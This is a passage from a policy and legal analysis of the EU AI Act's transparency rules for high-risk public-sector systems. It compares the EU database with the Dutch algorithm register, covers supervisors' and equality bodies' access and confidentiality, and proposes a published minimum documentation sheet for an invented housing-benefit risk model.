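The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the site confirm that exempted systems must be registered and that private deployers do not have to register. They add that providers must prove their identity, with documents that vary by country. The identity check should keep out fake companies, but it does not test whether a system's description is accurate.

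### The Dutch algorithm register

The Netherlands has more experience with a public register. Its national algorithm register opened in December 2022 with about a hundred entries and had roughly a thousand by 2025. The register is for public bodies only, but it also accepts programs with fixed rules, so a Dutch equivalent of Spain's BOSCO could appear in it.

Its standard form has fields for the algorithm's purpose and impact, the reasons for using it, the data, the technical method, the supplier, the legal basis and any impact assessments. Agencies can link to the source code. They can also describe human intervention, for which the EU database has no separate field.

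| | EU database | Dutch register |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI systems listed in Annex III, including self-exempted ones | Algorithms of public bodies, whether or not they are AI |
| Who enters the information | Providers and public deployers | Public bodies |
| Compulsory | Yes, once the duty applies | No statutory duty as of 2025 |
| Operating logic | Basic and concise description | Description of the technical method |
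| Human oversight | In the instructions for use; perhaps in the deployer's summary | Separate field |
| Source code | No | Optional link |

The form is good, but many agencies did not fill it in. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines government spending and performance, counted 433 AI systems that central government bodies were using or trying out. Only about 22 of them (5%) were in the register. Some of the others were small experiments whose absence mattered little, but a citizen who found no entry for an agency still could not conclude that it used no AI.

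The EU database should have fewer gaps, because registration is compulsory and Article 26 forbids public authorities to use a high-risk system that its provider has not registered. This ban gives providers a commercial reason to register, but it does not improve the quality of their descriptions. A Dutch agency that voluntarily writes two careful pages may inform the public better than a provider that writes the legal minimum.

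### What supervisors can demand

Under *Article 74*, a market surveillance authority can access much more information than the database contains. The provider must give the authority full access to the documentation and to the system's training, validation and testing data, as far as it needs them for its work. The authority can get this access remotely, for instance through a programming interface that lets it run its own tests.

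Source code is harder to obtain. The authority must make a reasoned request, need the code to assess whether the system complies, and have either exhausted tests and checks based on the data and documentation or found them insufficient. This order is sensible for a trained model, but checking the code first would be quicker for a program in which someone mistyped an eligibility rule.

Anyone who suspects a breach of the Act may complain to the authority. Suppose Ines does. The authority could obtain the Annex IV file, run the model on thousands of old cases and discover that it misreads irregular pay. It could then order the company to correct or withdraw the model. Ines would not receive the file, and the authority could not award her compensation or find her another flat.

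Which authority is responsible depends on the system. For a bank's credit model, it is normally the financial supervisor. The July amendment gave the AI Office, part of the European Commission, exclusive responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Exceptions include systems used in the administration of justice.

If Ines's software company had built the scoring tool on its own large language model, the AI Office would supervise the company, while a national authority would supervise the agency. Neither would cover the whole question of whether her caseworker could oversee the score properly, since that depends on both the tool's design and the caseworker's working conditions. The national authority can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

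### Access for equality and data protection bodies

Article 77 extends access to public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies. Its amended heading, shown in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77*, now includes cooperation with market surveillance authorities. Originally, these bodies could request documentation made under the Act and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. Since July 2026, they must request it from that authority, which must obtain it from the provider or deployer if necessary.

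The change spares companies separate requests for the same file under this article, and it lets an equality body with two lawyers rely on a supervisor that knows what to ask for. The amended text also covers "any information or documentation", in machine-readable form, where the original mentioned only documentation. But the equality body now depends on how quickly the supervisor acts, and the law requires an answer "without undue delay" but sets no fixed deadline.

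The European Union made clear that these bodies keep any powers they have under other laws. The Dutch data protection authority could therefore still demand scorecards directly from a benefits agency, as it did in the childcare case. An equality body without such powers could lose more from the new procedure.

If the documents do not show whether someone has broken equality law, *Article 77* lets the body ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests of the system. The authority must do so within a reasonable time and involve the body closely. The tests could be very useful for detecting indirect discrimination, because a model's effect on a group may not be visible in its code, as with the French family benefits score.

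Digital Austria's *Artificial Intelligence*, a government information page, explains that Article 77 is for public bodies whose supervisory or enforcement powers come from national legislation. Rights organisations such as Civio, AlgorithmWatch and La Quadrature du Net therefore have no access under it, whatever their expertise in algorithms.

### The duty of secrecy

Article 78 requires supervisors, and anyone else involved in applying the Act, to keep the information they obtain confidential. The interests it protects include intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code, along with public security and the conduct of investigations. Authorities may request only data that they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. The same duty of confidentiality applies to fundamental rights bodies when they obtain documents under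 Article 77.

Police, immigration and asylum authorities that develop their own systems keep the technical documentation on their premises. Market surveillance staff with the right security clearance can see it there immediately on request or get a copy.

The secrecy has limits. Article 78 refers to the exceptions in EU trade secrets law, which protect, among others, people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. The AI Office must also publish its decisions on breaches, including the names of the parties, the main content and any penalties, while protecting confidential information. A published decision could show that a company's model discriminated, but it probably wouldn't include the test data that proved it.

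According to the European Parliament's timeline, Article 78 has applied since August 2025, so the duty to keep the documentation confidential began more than two years before the duty to write it.

### Qualified transparency and its weak points

Legal scholars call this arrangement "qualified transparency", a term associated with Frank Pasquale's work on secret algorithms. It gives sensitive information to people who can assess it and are bound to protect it, instead of publishing it or keeping it completely secret. Kasia Söderlund, a legal scholar based in Sweden, argues in *High-Risk AI Transparency?* (2025) that the AI Act effectively does this through the powers of its oversight bodies. She thinks this could reduce the opacity caused by legal secrecy, but that challenges remain before the Act can achieve its aims.

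Confidential access can work, as it did when the Dutch data protection authority used it to find the discrimination in the childcare model. A trained inspector who has the scorecards, the data and the power to question officials can find more than a journalist with a published summary.

The same case shows how much depends on the supervisor deciding to investigate. The supervisor acted on a tip and reported only after the tax authority had stopped using the model. Articles 74 and 77 do not create the independent advance check that the Dutch court found lacking in the SyRI case.

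The public also has to trust a check it cannot repeat. If a supervisor examines the model and finds no breach, Ines cannot tell whether the supervisor tested 50,000 cases or only read the provider's summary. This is a particular concern when one government body examines another. Italy has chosen its national cybersecurity agency for market surveillance, and Spain has created an AI supervision agency attached to a ministry. The Act requires both to act impartially, but they may find it easier to challenge a software company than the ministry that pays benefits.

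A supervisor's access also does not help the caseworker when he opens a file. He does not receive the documentation the authority has seen, and he will learn of a flaw only if the authority acts on it and the provider or agency tells him.

Many member states were late in appointing their supervisors. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* explains that each member state must appoint at least one market surveillance authority. The deadline was 2 August 2025, but in July 2026 the European Union still gave delays in setting up national authorities as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Spain's agency, AESIA, was far enough along to appear in the trial database, where it is registered as the user of an "AI Emergency Response System" filed under employment.

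## Should authorities publish minimum documentation or release it on request?

Under the AI Act, a supervisor can obtain the full technical file on the model that scored Ines, but she and her caseworker have no right to see it. The demand for minimum documentation is that public authorities should publish a minimum of technical documentation, or release it on request, when they use a system that can irreversibly change a person's legal or financial position. This would give outsiders access to part of the information in the file.

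Ines's agency could argue that the word "irreversibly" excludes all its suspensions, because it pays arrears whenever it turns out to be wrong. It paid Ines her arrears, but she still lost her flat. A better test is whether repayment would put the person back where they were, but that depends on their savings as much as on the system. A law would probably do better to name the decisions it covers, such as those on benefits, public debts and residence permits, than to let each authority judge how much harm its decisions can do.

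### Who has asked for this

Nobody seems to have made exactly this demand in a formal document and tied it to Article 14, but several people and institutions have asked for parts of it.

The closest proposal comes from Pia Sombetzki of AlgorithmWatch, who advised the German parliament on the bill implementing the AI Act. Her *Die nationale Durchführung der europäischen KI-Verordnung* (2026) calls for a compulsory public register of the systems that federal authorities use. She wants transparency for every automated decision-making system in the public sector, high-risk or not, with more detail than the EU database requires. Her examples include the problem an AI system should solve, its effects on fundamental rights, its energy use and the people responsible for it. She does not cite Article 14 or single out irreversible decisions.

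*Ein verbindliches KI-Transparenzregister für Deutschland* (Vieth-Ditlmann, Lorenz and Botta, 2025), an earlier policy paper from the same organisation, argues for treating authorities differently from companies because people cannot avoid the state's decisions. A customer refused by one phone company can try another, but Ines cannot apply to a different housing benefit agency. In his own statement for the parliamentary hearing, the legal scholar Jonas Botta (2026) lists the missing register among the bill's gaps.

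The digital rights group epicenter.works objected to an Austrian bill that would let authorities issue fully automated decisions. In *KI in der Verwaltung, Allgemeine Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz, Verwaltungsstrafgesetz, Änderung (89/ME)*, Kneidinger and Lohninger (2026) argue that short deadlines and a lack of transparency would make these decisions hard to appeal, so the people affected would bear the risk of the system's errors.

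Poland's ombudsman, Rzecznik Praw Obywatelskich (2025), criticised a draft law under which someone who complained about an AI system would learn only that the authority had received the complaint and had opened and closed proceedings. He wanted the ministry to reconsider the complainant's status and secure rights to match it, such as access to the file and an appeal. The European Ombudsman's request was closer to Article 14. She asked that all AI systems supporting the European Commission's decisions, including those that are not high-risk, remain under effective human oversight and allow the Commission to give reasons for its decisions. She suggested doing this through a voluntary code of conduct.

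Petitions have been more general. *Petition No 0710/2025* (2025), submitted to the European Parliament on behalf of the Digital Humanism Initiative, seeks support for the AI Act and the EU's other digital laws as a whole.

Campaigners for registers mostly defend them on grounds of democratic control and legal protection. Whether publication would also improve human oversight depends on what authorities publish.

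### A specimen sheet

The sheet below covers the invented city's risk model, which scores 50,000 households. "Public" means that the AI Act requires the item to be in the EU database once registration applies.

| Item | Specimen entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Finds households that may not be entitled to their housing benefit | Annex IV; public |
| Legal basis | Section 12 of the city's housing benefit rules | New |
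| Inputs | Household members, address changes, declared income, payroll data. Nationality not used | Annex IV; public in outline |
| Model type | Trained statistical model; cannot give reasons for a single score | Annex IV; public in outline |
| Error rates by group | Wrongly flags 4% of honest households with steady pay and 9% of those with irregular pay. About four in five flags are wrong | Provider's tests: Annex IV, perhaps public in the instructions for use. Results in this city: new |
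| Threshold | Scores of 80 or more go to a caseworker. The agency chose this figure | New if the agency sets it |
| What the overseer sees | Score, red bar, two buttons. About six minutes per file | Screen: Annex IV, perhaps public in the instructions. Time per file: new |
| Override rate | Caseworkers cleared 245 of 3,050 flags (8%) | New |
| Change log | January: provider retrained the model. June: agency lowered the threshold from 85 to 80 | Provider's changes: Annex IV, not public. Agency's changes: new |
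| Contact | Name and phone number of the responsible unit; how to appeal | Agency's contact details: public. Appeal information: new |

The error rates fit the earlier figures. Of the city's 49,000 honest households, 9,800 have irregular pay, and the model wrongly flags 882 of them. It also wrongly flags 1,568 of the other 39,200, which makes 2,450 in total.

The override rate is the most revealing entry because readers can compare it with the error rate. If about 80% of flags are wrong and caseworkers clear only 8% of all flags, they are either not checking or cannot tell what to look for. Readers can see this without the source code, but they need both rates, since clearing 8% would be excellent if 8% of flags were wrong.

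For the same reason, any minimum documentation should include figures. Sombetzki's examples include fairness and explainability as system requirements, but not error rates or overrides. An agency can always write favourably about its commitment to fairness, but it would find it harder to do the same about that 8%.

For a system built on a large language model, the sheet would need at least one more line, stating how often two runs on the same file disagree. Kneidinger and Lohninger point out that such a system can produce different outputs from the same input, which makes its errors hard to reproduce. Ines's caseworker should know that her score could, for example, be 87 on Monday and 62 on Tuesday with no change to her file.

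### What the sheet could do for Article 14

Publication could help fairly directly because, on the thin reading of Article 14(4), the sheet contains what the caseworker needs to interpret a score. If he learns that the model wrongly flags people with irregular pay more than twice as often as others, he has a reason to check Ines's payslips before he suspends anything. Her welfare adviser can cite the same figure in an appeal, and the agency cannot easily dispute a number it published.

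Outsiders could also find errors that the agency has missed or ignored. La Quadrature du Net found details in the code of the French family benefits score that the agency's explanatory note had left out. A sheet contains less information than code, but far more people can read it.

Publication's effect on purchasing is more speculative. An official who must write on a public page that a model "cannot give reasons for a single score" may ask suppliers for one that can. This seems plausible, especially if local journalists read the page, but nobody seems to have shown that existing registers change what authorities buy.

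The counter-argument is that Article 14, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, concerns the design and use of the system, and publishing documentation on the city's website changes neither. The caseworker has six minutes per file and will not spend two of them reading that website. If he needs the error rates, the provider should put them in the instructions for use or, better, on his screen.

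This is legally correct, because a provider's compliance with Article 14 depends on how the system is designed, whether or not the agency publishes a sheet about it. But someone still has to check whether oversight works, and the supervisor may not do so for years. A complaint pointing out that only 8% of flags were cleared although 80% were wrong would give the supervisor a concrete reason to investigate.

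Publishing an override rate can also do harm. A manager who dislikes the 8% might tell staff to clear every fifth file, which would raise the rate without improving their judgement. The agency should therefore also publish how many of the wrong flags its caseworkers caught. In the specimen they caught 245 of 2,450, or 10%, and clearing files at random would barely exceed that unless they cleared a great many. To calculate this figure, the agency must recheck a random sample of flags from scratch, which is the expensive part.

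### Five objections

A competitor that learns how a model works may copy it without paying for the research. Söderlund explains that EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is secret, if its secrecy gives it commercial value, and if its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The protection has no time limit. Trade secrecy can make even a simple decision tree opaque to everyone outside the company.

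Most of the new items on the specimen sheet belong to the agency, which chose the threshold, assigned the staff and counted the overrides. Publishing error rates is harder to justify, because a supplier with a bad model profits from keeping them secret, but a court should hesitate to protect that profit when people's rent depends on the model. The supplier has a much stronger case for keeping the weights and training methods secret, and the sheet omits them.

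*Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) proposes a procedure for disputed items, modelled on the CJEU's Dun & Bradstreet judgment. The company must support its trade secrecy claim with evidence, an authority rules on the claim and records its reasons, and as much as possible becomes public. The article concerns general-purpose models, whose providers must publish a summary of their training data, but the procedure would suit a benefits model at least as well.

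**Gaming.** People who know how a system detects them can avoid detection. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* gives the example of a student who learns how a university's cheating detector works.

The threshold on the specimen sheet would not help a dishonest claimant much, because she does not know her score, but the inputs might. If claimants read that address changes count, some may stop reporting when they move, including honest ones who are afraid of a check. The French family benefits score had a similar weakness because it counted repeated corrections to declared income. An agency could publish broad categories and withhold the few indicators that work only if nobody knows them. It should then state on the sheet that it has withheld something and have a supervisor confirm the reason.

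In the BOSCO case, Spain's Supreme Court did not accept a general warning about attackers as a reason to withhold source code, and the specimen sheet contains no code. The exact version of a large language model may be an exception to publication. Knowing it could help someone hide instructions in a document they upload, so an agency might reasonably give that detail only to supervisors.

Measuring error rates costs much more than filling in the sheet. Suppose the invented city needs 16 hours to write the sheet and three hours to investigate each of 200 randomly chosen flags. At €50 an hour, the writing costs €800 and the investigations €30,000, or about 62 cents per household in total. A sample of 200 gives a decent estimate of the overall error rate but only a rough one for each group.

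A small town would get much worse value. A town of 500 households using the same model would have about 30 flags. Investigating all of them would cost €4,500, or €9 per household, and 30 cases are too few to give a reliable result. Towns that use the same model should pool their checks. An exemption for small authorities, like the one in France, spares them the work but doesn't help their residents.

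Publication can also save money. Sombetzki expects authorities to find existing systems in a register instead of building their own, and wants the register to exchange data with the EU database so that nobody has to enter the same facts twice. A bill published by the Hessischer Landtag (2025) would introduce a public register in the German state of Hesse. According to the bill, AI creates extra work for the state's administration, but savings are expected too.

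Published documentation can contain too little information to be useful. Botta (2025), in *Ein KI-Transparenzregister für die öffentliche Verwaltung*, examined Germany's voluntary federal register, which opened in early 2025. The register listed 186 systems with only short descriptions, some of which repeated the project's title, and assigned risk classes without explaining them. The Swiss canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden opened a register in 2024 with four systems and very little information on each.

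Detailed documents can also fail. If an agency retrains its model but leaves last year's error rates online, readers will trust figures that no longer apply. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* warns that incorrect documentation is worse than none. Margoni and King criticise the European Commission's template for training data summaries because it relies on narrative description and leaves too many choices to the companies. The resulting summaries may look transparent without letting anyone verify them.

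These failures are a good argument against voluntary registers with free-text boxes, but a weaker one against a sheet with fixed fields, dated figures and a person responsible for updating them. Most claimants would still never open the sheet, but a welfare adviser who reads it once can use it for many clients.

### Publication, requests and confidential access compared

Botta uses two terms from German contract law to distinguish access on request from publication. Under freedom of information law, citizens have to collect the information the state owes them (*Holschuld*), whereas with a public register the state has to deliver it (*Bringschuld*).

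| | Publication by default | Access on request | Confidential access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can check | Anyone | People who know what to ask for and can wait | Supervisors, courts and, through supervisors, equality bodies |
| What they can check | The sheet | Specifications, tests and perhaps code, minus exceptions | The full file, the data and, if necessary, the code |
| How soon | Before first use, if the law requires it | From a few weeks to several years | When the supervisor decides to look |
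| Main cost | Measuring errors and keeping the sheet current | Staff time for each request; lawyers if the authority refuses | Expert inspectors |
| Main weakness | Vague or outdated entries | The system may be unknown to those it affects | The public cannot repeat the check |

Requests can yield more detail than a minimum documentation sheet. Botta thinks applicants can generally obtain at least an algorithm's main parameters unless a public or private interest prevents it. But BOSCO and iBorderCtrl show that obtaining the rest can take a long time, and some people cannot make a request at all. When Botta wrote in 2025, Bavaria and Lower Saxony had no freedom of information law. Until the federal register opened, the public got most of its overview of AI in the German federal administration because members of parliament kept questioning the government about it.

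Greece has chosen a compromise. Botta reports that public bodies there must assess an algorithm's risks before using it and record the results in a register, but they have to produce the register only when asked. This ensures that the register exists when someone requests it, though an authority can still ignore the request, as in the BOSCO case.

Confidential access allows the most thorough check, if somebody carries it out. Söderlund sees limits in the Act's reliance on providers' own conformity assessments, in the number of tasks national supervisors have, and in the complexity that remains once secrecy is lifted. Staffing may be the most immediate problem. In August 2025, according to Sombetzki, the German government planned 99.7 posts for supervision under the AI Act, but the bill she reviewed in March 2026 included only 33.2. In April 2026, Kneidinger and Lohninger wrote that Austria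 still had no independent supervisor for AI in public administration.

A staff shortage would also delay equality bodies, which have depended on these supervisors for documentation under the Act since the July 2026 amendment. Before the amendment, Amnesty International's *Open Letter* warned that such a change could undermine the independence of bodies that protect fundamental rights.

The three routes work best together, because none gives every reader what they need in time. For general-purpose models, the AI Act already sends different information to supervisors, to companies that build on the model, and to the public. An authority's high-risk system could have a similar arrangement:

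1. The agency publishes the sheet before it first uses the system and updates it after every change.
2. Anyone can request the functional specification, the test cases and the detailed results by group. The agency must answer within a month and may withhold only passages for which it gives a specific reason.
3. Supervisors and courts receive everything, and the supervisor publishes a short note on what it tested and what it found.

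Under this arrangement, Ines's adviser could read the sheet on the day of the suspension in March. A statistician could use the detailed results to check whether some people with irregular pay, such as single parents, fare worse than the group's overall 9%. The supervisor's note would give the public at least some way to judge a check that they cannot repeat.

If a government will do only one of these things, it should probably publish the sheet. The sheet reveals less than the full file, but it is the only document that could reach Ines before she falls behind on her rent. A right to request documents is of little use to someone who does not know that the agency has a model.

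### What a member state may require

The AI Act harmonises AI rules across the EU, which raises the question of whether a country may add its own publication duty. Article 1 of the Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), lists improving the internal market and protecting fundamental rights among its aims. A recital in a French text from the Council of the European Union states that diverging national rules could fragment the market and that operators should therefore have uniform duties. Recital 1 of the Act states more directly that member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorises it.

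A supplier could reasonably argue that if 27 countries each required a different sheet, a small company would need a lawyer in each of them before it could sell its model abroad. The supplier could also point out that the Act expressly lets member states adopt rules more favourable to workers but has no such clause for benefit claimants. The European Union also says, in a recital to the July 2026 amendment, that the supervision and enforcement of national laws should not create overlaps or divergent enforcement.

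Sombetzki relies on Botta's analysis to argue that a national register is nevertheless lawful. Its purpose is to make public administration transparent, and it would conflict with the Act only if it hindered free movement or made the Act's own transparency duties harder to fulfil. The Netherlands already had a register when the EU adopted the Act. If the legislators had meant the EU database to replace it, she reasons, they would have had to say so.

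Gaps in the Act support her argument. *The AI Act from the perspective of administrative law* observes that the Act has no chapter on public authorities and does not directly address how they should give reasons for decisions based on opaque models, or what legal basis automated decisions need. Member states have to settle those questions in national law in any case. On complaints, the Polish ombudsman similarly argues that the Act, though highly harmonised, leaves national legislators the freedom they need to give people effective remedies.

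Her side seems to have the better argument, as long as the duty falls on the authority. A law requiring every agency to publish how often its staff override the model regulates the agency's conduct, while a ban on selling benefits models without publishing their weights regulates the product and would be much harder to defend. Purchasing conditions lie in between. An agency that buys only from suppliers who agree to the sheet is choosing as a customer, but if the law requires every agency to do so, the effect on a foreign supplier is close to a sales ban. A government could reduce the risk by using the Act's own categories and accepting one sheet in a common format from every supplier.

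The duty of secrecy in Article 78 still leaves agencies room to publish. It covers information that supervisors and others obtain while applying the Act, so it does not cover an agency's count of its own overrides, which the agency did not obtain from anyone. If the agency receives part of the provider's technical file, the provider might argue that the agency is also involved in applying the Act and is therefore bound by secrecy. A contract that permits publication would be the safest solution. For police and border systems, the Act deliberately keeps database entries from the public. A national law requiring publication of the same details would undermine that choice, but national law could still require figures on how many people the systems affect.

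Freedom of information law is the safest legal basis for access on request because it covers documents that an authority holds, whatever technology they describe. However, it does not require the authority to create documents. If no law requires the authority to measure its error rates, it may have no figures to release.

A national constitution may set tighter limits than EU law. Sombetzki concedes that Germany's fundamental right to freedom of information covers only sources that are already generally accessible, so parliament would have to create the register by statute. The federal parliament can bind federal authorities, but it can make rules for state authorities only where they carry out federal law. If a city scores applicants for a purely local benefit, its state would have to impose the duty.
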